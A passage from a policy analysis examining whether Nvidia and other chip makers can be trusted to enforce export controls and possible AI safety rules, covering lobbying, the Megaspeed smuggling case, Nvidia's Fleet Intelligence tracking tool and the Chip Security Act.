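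Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it never deprived American customers to serve others, so the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist". It compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that it had dismissed as "doomer science fiction". According to Eastland, Banks later complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

The White House took Nvidia's side. By late September, its AI adviser, David Sacks, was pressing Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed it anyway in October. White House officials then urged Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025), and in December lawmakers left it out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying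 Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes the outcome as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, which had supported the measure.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Nvidia's doing. The administration had its own reasons, since it wanted American chips to spread around the world and had recently made deals on sales to China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* also argued against the bill from outside the company. If lobbying did help, it was cheap compared with tight export controls, whose cost Nvidia had put at $5.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025). That is 1,100 times what Banks says Nvidia spent on lobbying.

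A maker that can get rules relaxed has less need to break them. It could also use the same influence to protect itself after breaking a rule, for example by persuading officials to settle for a small fine.

Nvidia's influence in Congress has not lasted. By December 2026 the scandal around Huang had turned many lawmakers against the company. Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, was one of three that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the defence package. It would stop chip makers from selling Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, to China for at least 18 months. But this shift in Congress took about a year, and a prohibited training run could finish in less time.

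### A government share of the sales

In 2025 the US government decided to allow H20 exports to China again after Huang lobbied at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. In August the government also gained a financial interest in the sales it was regulating, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the two sides structured the payments as voluntary, a US official said in BNN Bloomberg's *How the world’s most valuable company got caught in the middle* (2025).

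A second deal, in December 2025, covered the more powerful H200. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Huang told House investigators that Trump first asked for half of the proceeds, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. Meeks says Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned that there was no legal way to simply hand the government a share of the profits.

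HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* describes the administration's answer, an import tariff. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers must travel to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects 25%, before going on to China. The exporter must also certify that American customers have enough chips. The GAIN AI Act had roughly the same aim, but here officials start from the exporter's own statement.

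The payments have probably been small. According to the Tax Policy Center, one research firm expected the 15% deal to raise about $2 billion. In July 2026 Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By the end of May, the administration had approved far more, nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

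The effect on the government's incentives could outlast these deals. A government that takes a quarter of each licensed sale has a reason to grant more licences and ask fewer questions about the buyers. It earns nothing from smuggled chips, because they aren't routed through the United States. The arrangement should therefore make officials more lenient about what they license but, if anything, keener to stop diversion. The equivalent under a safety rule would be a regulator that sold exemptions, so the maker would not need to bypass the rule.

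Nvidia also had input into the licence conditions. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200, that Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and that Teter explained the Chinese companies' position on a call with US agencies. The department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants. That practice is reasonable, since an applicant often knows best whether a condition is workable. Nobody has established whether the edits changed the conditions.

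Meeks also questions the $25 million that Nvidia gave towards Trump's White House ballroom about a month before the export deal. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* notes that he offered no evidence that the licences depended on the donation.

### A maker that needs no customers

Outside pressure would be weakest against a maker that didn't need to sell chips. An example would be a maker of Nvidia's size that stopped selling, used its whole output to train and run its own AI, and ignored a rule that limits training.

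This would normally be a bad bargain. The maker gives up the price of every chip it keeps, so it has to expect to earn more than that by running the chip, after paying for electricity and a data centre. The price already reflects what AI companies expect to earn from the chip, so the maker would have to earn more from it than they could. Based on its latest quarterly figures, Nvidia would give up $115.8 billion in sales every three months and still pay about $29 billion to produce the chips.

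A safety rule could give a chip maker a reason to keep chips it would otherwise sell. If customers may not train models above a certain size, chips are worth less to them and the price falls. A maker that exempts its own chips from the rule can still train such models, so the chips it keeps lose none of their value. The stricter the rule is for customers, the more the maker gains by exempting itself.

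The maker could also keep only some of its chips. Holding back 5% would cost Nvidia about $5.8 billion a quarter in sales, while customers kept paying for the other 95%. If the industry shipped another 20 million H100s' worth of chips and Nvidia made 62.5% of them, that 5% would be the equivalent of 625,000 H100s. That would be enough for a serious AI programme, and holding them back would be much harder to spot than a complete halt to sales. Customers would also keep some influence, because the maker would still need their money.

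In the complete version, the maker no longer sells to customers, so they have no orders to cancel. They would keep the chips they already own but depend on the maker for firmware updates. Rival makers could sell to these customers, but that would hardly hurt a firm that no longer wanted their business. In the deterrence condition, the business a maker loses after being caught would fall almost to zero.

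Investors would matter more than before, at least at first, because the maker would need savings or loans until its AI earned enough. Staff would also matter, because the maker would need people to build and run the data centres.

TSMC and SK Hynix could still cut off the maker's supply of new chips and memory. This would stop it from expanding, but AI chips last several years, so the maker could complete many training runs on the chips it already had.

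Cutting off the electricity would work at once. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. A million H100s would therefore need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a utility would still notice the site. But the maker could defend itself by generating its own power.

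The state can impose fines, arrest managers and seize the chips. The other surviving pressures depend on the state more than they seem to. A utility would be very unlikely to disconnect a large customer just because it suspected a violation, and TSMC would probably wait for an official order too. If the US government tolerated the violation, or wanted the resulting AI for itself, most of these pressures could fail together. Taiwan and South Korea could still tell their companies to stop supplying the maker, but they would have to be willing to defy the US government.

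### How close Google and Nvidia come

Google already trains Gemini, one of the leading families of AI models, on chips it designs. At the end of 2025 it owned more AI computing power than any other company, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI. If a safety rule relied on chip makers to police their users, Google would largely be policing itself.

Google has plenty to lose by breaking a safety rule, although very little of that is chip sales. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that a large part of Google's computing power is not available to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the company. Cloud customers could leave if Google broke a rule, and Google also depends on TSMC and Broadcom.

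Nvidia is less like the imagined maker. It publishes its own AI models, invests in AI companies, and confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These activities mostly support its main business, since freely available models give more people a reason to buy GPUs. The four largest owners of AI computing power are Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Even if Nvidia kept its entire share of the next 20 million H100s' worth of chips, it would own about 31% of the world's total, and its customers would notice the missing deliveries long before then.

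But it wouldn't need that much to compete. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers still use only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

### Buyers that design their own chips

Nvidia's dominance may be temporary, because its largest customers now design their own chips. One forum post imagined Nvidia leading the AI race, but its writer later accepted much of this argument in the comments and admitted to having underestimated how far companies such as Meta and Amazon had got with their own chips.

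A lot of evidence supports the objection. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) reports that Google has opened TPU sales to outside customers, that Meta and OpenAI are developing chips with Broadcom, and that about 150 start-ups are working on more than 200 designs. Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year, to $16.7 billion in the three months to August 2026, and AMD's data-centre revenue nearly doubled.

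So far this growth has not displaced Nvidia. Its share of computing power has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025, and Google and Amazon still spend most of their investment budgets on its products, according to Huxiu. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training to inference, the running of finished models, where competitors had hoped to do better. Many of these competitors also depend on TSMC to make their chips, which limits how fast they can expand.

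If the objection is right, customers will be able to punish Nvidia more easily by buying elsewhere. But many of the new designers are AI developers or cloud companies that want the chips for their own data centres. Like Google, each would have to enforce a safety rule on itself, so the third premise would become less true of Nvidia and more true of its former customers. There would also be more makers to watch. If each has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply falls from 59% with five makers to 35% with ten.

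## How Nvidia and its partners have policed US export controls

Since 2022 the United States has relied on Nvidia and its partners to keep advanced chips away from forbidden buyers. This is the closest thing to a real test of the argument. The evidence varies in quality. Some of it comes from government records and admissions under oath, but much of it comes from criminal charges, unnamed sources and witnesses who contradict each other.

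### "No diversion"

In November 2025 Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He had also insisted that Nvidia's AI servers were too big to smuggle. GZERO Media compares the servers to refrigerators and says they weigh several thousand pounds, but they still fit in a shipping container.

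By December, US prosecutors had charged smuggling rings with trying to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China, TRT World reported. A ring in Texas allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from the shipments. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million.

The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026 that, under the current administration, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The statement does not include how many of them have pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. There is also evidence outside these cases that restricted chips reach China. GZERO Media notes that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted Nvidia chips throughout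 2025 and 2026, and that the purchases are a matter of public record. Chinese vendors can sell the chips openly because US law doesn't apply to them.

### Dummy servers

The most elaborate of the alleged schemes involved employees of the server builder Super Micro. The Justice Department has charged them for allegedly sending $510 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, GZERO Media reports. The alleged smugglers used "dummy servers" to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to the allegations.

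This kind of trick works because warehouse inspectors count the machines and compare the serial numbers on their labels with the paperwork. If someone has moved the real servers and stuck their labels on stand-ins, everything matches. An inspector could detect the swap by switching on a sample of machines and requesting a signed attestation from each chip, which a stand-in can't produce because it has no genuine key. That takes more time and skill than counting machines, and US rules did not require it.

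The case concerns Nvidia's partner, and nothing in GZERO Media's account suggests that Nvidia took part. If the charges are true, staff at a company that checks buyers helped deceive inspectors. Nvidia would have been deceived too, but it would not have lost money, because it is paid when a server builder buys the chips.

### Megaspeed's purchases and Nvidia's checks

Nvidia had a much closer relationship with the Singapore company Megaspeed, which joined its cloud partner programme in 2023 and so got priority access to the latest chips. Megaspeed named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners". This partnership was not in itself a sign of smuggling, because Chinese companies could lawfully rent computing power abroad until the Commerce Department began to close that route in November 2026. Megaspeed went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according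 to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The joint statement gives these dates and says the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but it announces no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. GZERO Media reports an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

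Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners. Bloomberg later found that the count was 50,000 chips too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The error may have been innocent, since server builders made these sales and Nvidia would have had to collect the figures from them, and one large builder could have left some out. Either way, an investigator who compared Megaspeed's warehouses with Nvidia's count would not have known that 50,000 more chips existed.

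Nvidia also carried out inspections, and in mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that they had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips were there. Nvidia had told officials in Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of those operators told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed might have moved its machines out after the visits, or Nvidia might have given the officials a wrong list. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified Bloomberg's findings.

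Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated to House investigators that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republicans wrote this summary, and its headings are unfriendly to Nvidia. For a customer with tens of thousands of chips, a discrepancy of 50 could easily be a clerical error. But if smugglers knew that Nvidia tolerated 50 missing chips per buyer, they could set up a thousand small buyers and divert 50,000.

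### A sales ban with two dates

Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed, but accounts of when and why differ. Huang told senators Teter had imposed the ban after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

| Account | Date of the ban | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
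| Commerce and Justice Departments, November 2026 | June 2025 | None | Department of Justice |
| Nvidia's spokesman, November 2026 | June 2025 | None reported | Stanciuc |
| Teter to a White House official, around August 2026 (from an unnamed source) | None reported | Bad publicity about Alice Huang | Stanciuc |
| Teter to House investigators, December 2026 | October 2025 | None reported | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
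| Huang to the Senate, December 2026 | June 2025 | Blocked inspections | Engadget, The Korea Times |

Nvidia may have put Megaspeed on a list in June and enforced a full block only in October, but nobody has publicly said so. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and that the answer was no. That is hard to reconcile with either date, because a company that had already imposed a ban would have had little reason to say this.

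Nvidia's chips reached Megaspeed after the ban, whichever date it began. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Blackwell-generation GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or about $45,000 each. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has let it send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, but these are unlikely to account for so many new chips. Some of the shipment could have been an old order that arrived late.

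Teter's interview suggests a simpler explanation. According to the committee's summary, he indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server builders about the sales block. The summary doesn't make clear whether he meant the ban on Megaspeed or a wider one on companies connected with Alice Huang. If he meant the Megaspeed ban, Nvidia stopped selling to a customer that bought mostly from other companies, and may not have told those companies to stop.

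The imports may still have been legal. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* explains that the Commerce Department did not add Malaysia to the countries for which exporters generally need a chip licence until a year later. There is also no public proof that these chips left Malaysia. The imports show that Nvidia's own ban failed, but they do not establish smuggling.

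### An undisclosed conflict of interest

Jensen Huang had a conflict of interest during this period. He testified that he had a sexual relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 to early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, and he did not report it to Nvidia's board or the government. US officials have accused her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but the allegation is unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators reached no conclusion, China denies the allegation, and Jensen Huang says he does not believe it.

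The conflict of interest matters even if the allegation is false. The head of the company checking Megaspeed had a personal reason to view Megaspeed favorably, and the directors who might have removed him from the matter did not know about it.

It is harder to say whether this affected Nvidia's conduct. In 2025 Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed met Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. Teter, who learned of the meeting by email, understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was happening. He spoke to Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed, then to Jeffrey Kessler at the Commerce Department, who referred him to enforcement officials. They replied that it would be "highly unusual" to tell him about a continuing investigation. House investigators asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to make these inquiries as a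 favour to Alice Huang, and he said one "must consider the possibility".

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a more serious claim from The New York Times that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and that prosecutors at the Justice Department took over the case towards the end of 2025. Commerce's spokesman replied that its officials had handled the matter correctly. This sequence doesn't show that Nvidia caused the transfer, and it isn't obvious that a company trying to protect a customer would want one, since the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. But the transfer may still have delayed the case, and the joint statement a year later announced no charges.

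### The blacklisting of November 2026

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Officials will now normally refuse a licence to export anything covered by the US rules to these companies.

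Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, doubts that the listing has much effect. The listing omits the Footnote 4 designation, which extends the controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

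Senator Maria Cantwell had complained a week earlier that the department delayed action against Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. The listing came more than a year after Nvidia's own ban, whichever date is right. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) concludes that a supplier can cut off a customer without public notice before the government lists it. The ability to act sooner is an advantage of relying on the maker. A government agency has to build a case and get several departments to agree, whereas Nvidia can refuse a sale because something looks wrong.

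But to use this advantage, Nvidia has to tell its partners to refuse the customer too. GZERO Media reports that in November 2026 Nvidia instructed its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If it could halt shipments to four countries, it could presumably have told the same partners a year earlier to stop supplying one customer.

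### Tracking that was feasible in private

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated location-checking software and planned to offer it as an optional update, according to TRT World. Smugglers would not install it, so the tool would only help honest customers keep track of their own machines.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are. The association called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But according to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had taken a different position in private. When he discussed the technical side with them, he said, they told him that of course they could do it.

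Foster has an interest in saying so because it helps his bill. He acknowledged that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not confirm his account. But his account is consistent with the private demonstrations, and CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling the software version feasible. The association's objection may still have been sincere, because a tool that works for cooperative customers might fail against determined smugglers. However, the bill would accept inspections or sworn statements from companies as alternatives to the hardest method. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded that having chips signal their location was the cheapest option.

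Nvidia had a commercial reason for caution too. China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned it about whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. Nvidia denied this, but Chinese customers who could buy elsewhere might not take the risk.

In early October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking. The company did not answer directly. It said that the diversion the authorities and the media had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. By the end of November, Nvidia had made tracking compulsory for some customers.

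### What Fleet Intelligence covers

The compulsory tool, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, and on 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, such as Megaspeed. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

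A small program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source, so outsiders can see what it collects. It works with Nvidia's Hopper (including the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips. But it uses attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, to confirm that the chips are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A false report would therefore be easier to produce for a Hopper chip.

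Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for customers who refuse. The obvious penalty would be to stop supplying them, but Nvidia would then lose the sales.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. At the price of Megaspeed's imports, 100,000 chips would be worth about $4.5 billion, less than four days of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Coverage should grow once the requirement takes effect, but the requirement may not apply to a buyer that isn't a neocloud or claims not to be one.

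The tool also can't find a chip that never reports. To notice that one is missing, Nvidia has to compare the tool's records with a reliable list of what each customer bought. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's list for Megaspeed was 50,000 chips short.

### The hearing of 3 December

The press first reported Huang's relationship with Alice Huang on 29 October 2026. He resigned on 12 November as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him under pressure from President Trump and Vice President Vance.

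Huang spent more than 11 hours with House investigators on 1 December. He repeatedly said he didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made, according to Business Today's *Nvidia legal chief says Jensen Huang weighed China role for Alice Huang*. He said Teter was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and the relationship with Megaspeed. Teter testified the next day and, according to lawmakers, said he was not. Representative Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, thought Nvidia probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips, although he said Teter knew his subject and gave detailed accounts of Nvidia's customers.

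On 3 December Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He made his main admission there: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said he had first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*.

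Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded Huang of his 2025 claim that there was no chip diversion and accused him of lying to the public and investors. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, which is a narrower claim than the one he made to Bloomberg. He also said that Nvidia had banned Megaspeed five months before the Bloomberg interview because Nvidia could not complete its inspections. He said he learned of the ban only "sometime later" and could not recall when. He may therefore have given the assurance without knowing about the ban, but it would still have misled a regulator who relied on it.

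Huang still maintained that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He also pointed to a new chief compliance officer post, which reports to him and the board, and said the chief security officer will report directly to him. The board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Nvidia now has someone clearly responsible for compliance, which should help. The arrangement would be weakest in a case like Megaspeed, where the chief executive has an interest of his own and the compliance officer would need to go to the board without him.

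More testimony was due within weeks. The House Intelligence Committee asked Huang to appear at a classified hearing on 9 December, KIOS reports, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a closed session with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for 17 December. Engadget notes that reports, still unproven, emerged during Huang's hearing that Lutnick may have obstructed investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling.

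### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia denies selling restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and says it obeyed the export rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

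He is right about this in general. A chip may change hands several times before anyone diverts it, and Nvidia has no police powers in any of the countries along the way. Even a conscientious maker would miss some smuggling. If staff at a partner did help fool inspectors with dummy servers, it would be unfair to put all the blame on Nvidia.

The defence is weaker for Megaspeed because Nvidia knew the company. Megaspeed belonged to Nvidia's partner programme, and its chief executive met Nvidia's senior management. Bloomberg also found the November 2025 imports in Malaysian trade records, without access to the partner sales figures that Nvidia has.

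Whether diversion is as negligible as Nvidia claims depends on what the rule is for. The known cases may well be small compared with China's total computing capacity. But the $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy roughly 11,000 chips at the price of Megaspeed's imports. Smaller models and older chips would change that figure, but 11,000 chips in one place are enough for a large training run, and a safety rule might exist to prevent even one such run.

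### Weak checks or a deliberate bypass?

The public evidence fits weak checking better than a deliberate bypass of the controls. Nobody has shown that Nvidia decided to supply a smuggler, and a person familiar with the Justice Department's investigations says the company is not a target. Nvidia also banned Megaspeed, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to help that company. The failures look like those of a company that grew very fast and never decided who was responsible for compliance.

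However, a company may have weak checks because it prefers them that way, and the record doesn't rule this out. The ban on Megaspeed could show that Nvidia acted responsibly on a suspicion, or that it wanted to be able to say it had acted while its partners kept selling. US rules count awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge, so a ban prompted by blocked inspections might even make Nvidia's position worse if it knew about the later shipments. Finding out whether it knew would probably require its internal messages. Senators have asked Huang and Nvidia to preserve their messages, and Huang has admitted deleting some that he exchanged with Trump.

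On the whole, Nvidia tightened its checks when outsiders gave it a reason to. It banned Megaspeed after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records. It made Fleet Intelligence compulsory and created the compliance post a month after the scandal broke and a day before Huang faced the House. Fleet Intelligence is a partial exception, since Nvidia developed it about a year before the scandal, although Congress was already pressing for such a tool. This pattern suggests that outside pressure works, but that Nvidia does less without it.

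The record is biased toward failures, though, because reporters and prosecutors look for chips that got through. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many doubtful buyers it has refused. If it turned away hundreds of front companies for each one it missed, its checks would look much better than they do in the press. Nvidia could publish the number of refusals, and an auditor could confirm it.

The Megaspeed shipments crossed a border, so customs officials recorded them and a journalist could count them. Outsiders would lack this help with many safety rules. For example, no customs office would have a record if Nvidia signed firmware that let a customer's chips ignore a limit on training.

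## Laws and audits that bind chip makers

Nvidia's tracking requirement for overseas cloud companies is so far only a promise, which Nvidia could drop without breaking any law. A government can make such a promise binding by writing it into a statute or an export licence and punishing breaches. But it can only punish breaches it learns about, so if all its information comes from the chip maker, a legal duty may work little better than the promise.

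### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to create such a duty is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By November it was in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed to include it in the final version, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang. As of that date, Congress still had to pass the whole package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, Eastland notes, so the Act will probably become law.

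*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out the terms in detail. Huizenga filed this version for the House defence bill on 28 June. People familiar with the later negotiations told Eastland that the bills changed very little, but small changes in their wording could matter a lot.

The June text covers chips and servers that the export rules already class as advanced AI hardware, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and network switches. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether the chip has illegally gone to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Breaking the requirement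 would count as breaking the main export-control law, with the same penalties.

The duty seems to apply only when a chip moves or changes hands, so a GPU that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2025 could stay there without any mechanism. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks Nvidia could in principle add location checks to chips it has already exported through an ordinary firmware update, but the June text does not require Commerce to demand this.

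The text also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which the chip industry opposes as a security risk, or location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware. Commerce also need not apply the rules to foundries, unless they also design the chips, or to any chip inside the United States. These clauses don't forbid Commerce from doing any of this under other laws.

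Leaving out domestic chips makes sense for a law against smuggling, but it would be a very large gap in a safety rule because American customers buy most of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could sign special firmware for a data centre in Texas, or keep 100,000 chips there for its own use, without breaching this Act.

An early version came closer to a safety rule. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, lists "workload verification methods", or ways of checking what a chip is computing, among the things for Commerce to study. The June 2026 list no longer mentions them.

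### Who would do the checking

In the bill, "mechanism" includes technology in the chip, inspections, and company paperwork. Commerce would choose which kinds to accept and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

One mechanism the text permits is a periodic inspection or inventory where the chips should be, but it doesn't specify who carries this out. An inspector from the Bureau of Industry and Security would be independent of the chip maker. So would an outside auditor of the kind Avellar and Grunewald want the Bureau to accredit, if the maker did not choose and pay the auditor. But Nvidia's own staff could also count the servers, as they did at Megaspeed.

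Another route is for a company to state periodically that it can account for all its chips. The bill calls these statements "attestations", although they need not involve cryptography. An American company can use this route if Commerce determines that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit Microsoft, for example, for the Nvidia GPUs in its data centres abroad. Microsoft is independent of Nvidia, so it could expose a false record of Nvidia's sales, but it would be vouching for itself as a user. If Google certified its own TPUs abroad, it would be their maker, owner and checker.

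The bill also permits timed location checks through "a trusted landmark server". It does not specify who must trust the server or who should run it, so Commerce could accept servers that Nvidia runs.

Finally, Commerce could accept any other method, or combination of methods, that it finds convincing. The June text does not require the checker to be independent of the maker under any of these options. Commerce could add that requirement in its regulations, and whether it does may matter more than which technology it picks.

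Commerce itself would be able to verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a register of where each one is and who uses it, and demand the information for the register from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing them. Under the July 2025 draft, it could demand this information only from holders of an export licence or other authorisation. The wider power would let officials ask Nvidia, the server builders and the resellers for records of the same sales and compare them. In Megaspeed's case, that might have exposed the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count before a journalist found them.

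The register is optional, however. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, argues that it should be compulsory, partly because its records could later help verify an international AI treaty. This seems right, because an inspector can't know which chips are missing without an independent list of them.

### Long deadlines and a weaker duty to report

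Lawmakers have delayed or weakened several of the bill's requirements since May 2025. The table compares the original bill, the text the House committee passed in March 2026, and Huizenga's June version.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within one year | Optional |
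| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and draft regulations by late September. The first requirement would be due by the end of 2027. The first study of stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have two more years to impose them. Rehman considers this four-year total far too long given how quickly AI is advancing, and she suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. She also points out that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster if it wanted to. Nvidia already has tracking software in general use, so a year seems more than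 enough time for a basic version.

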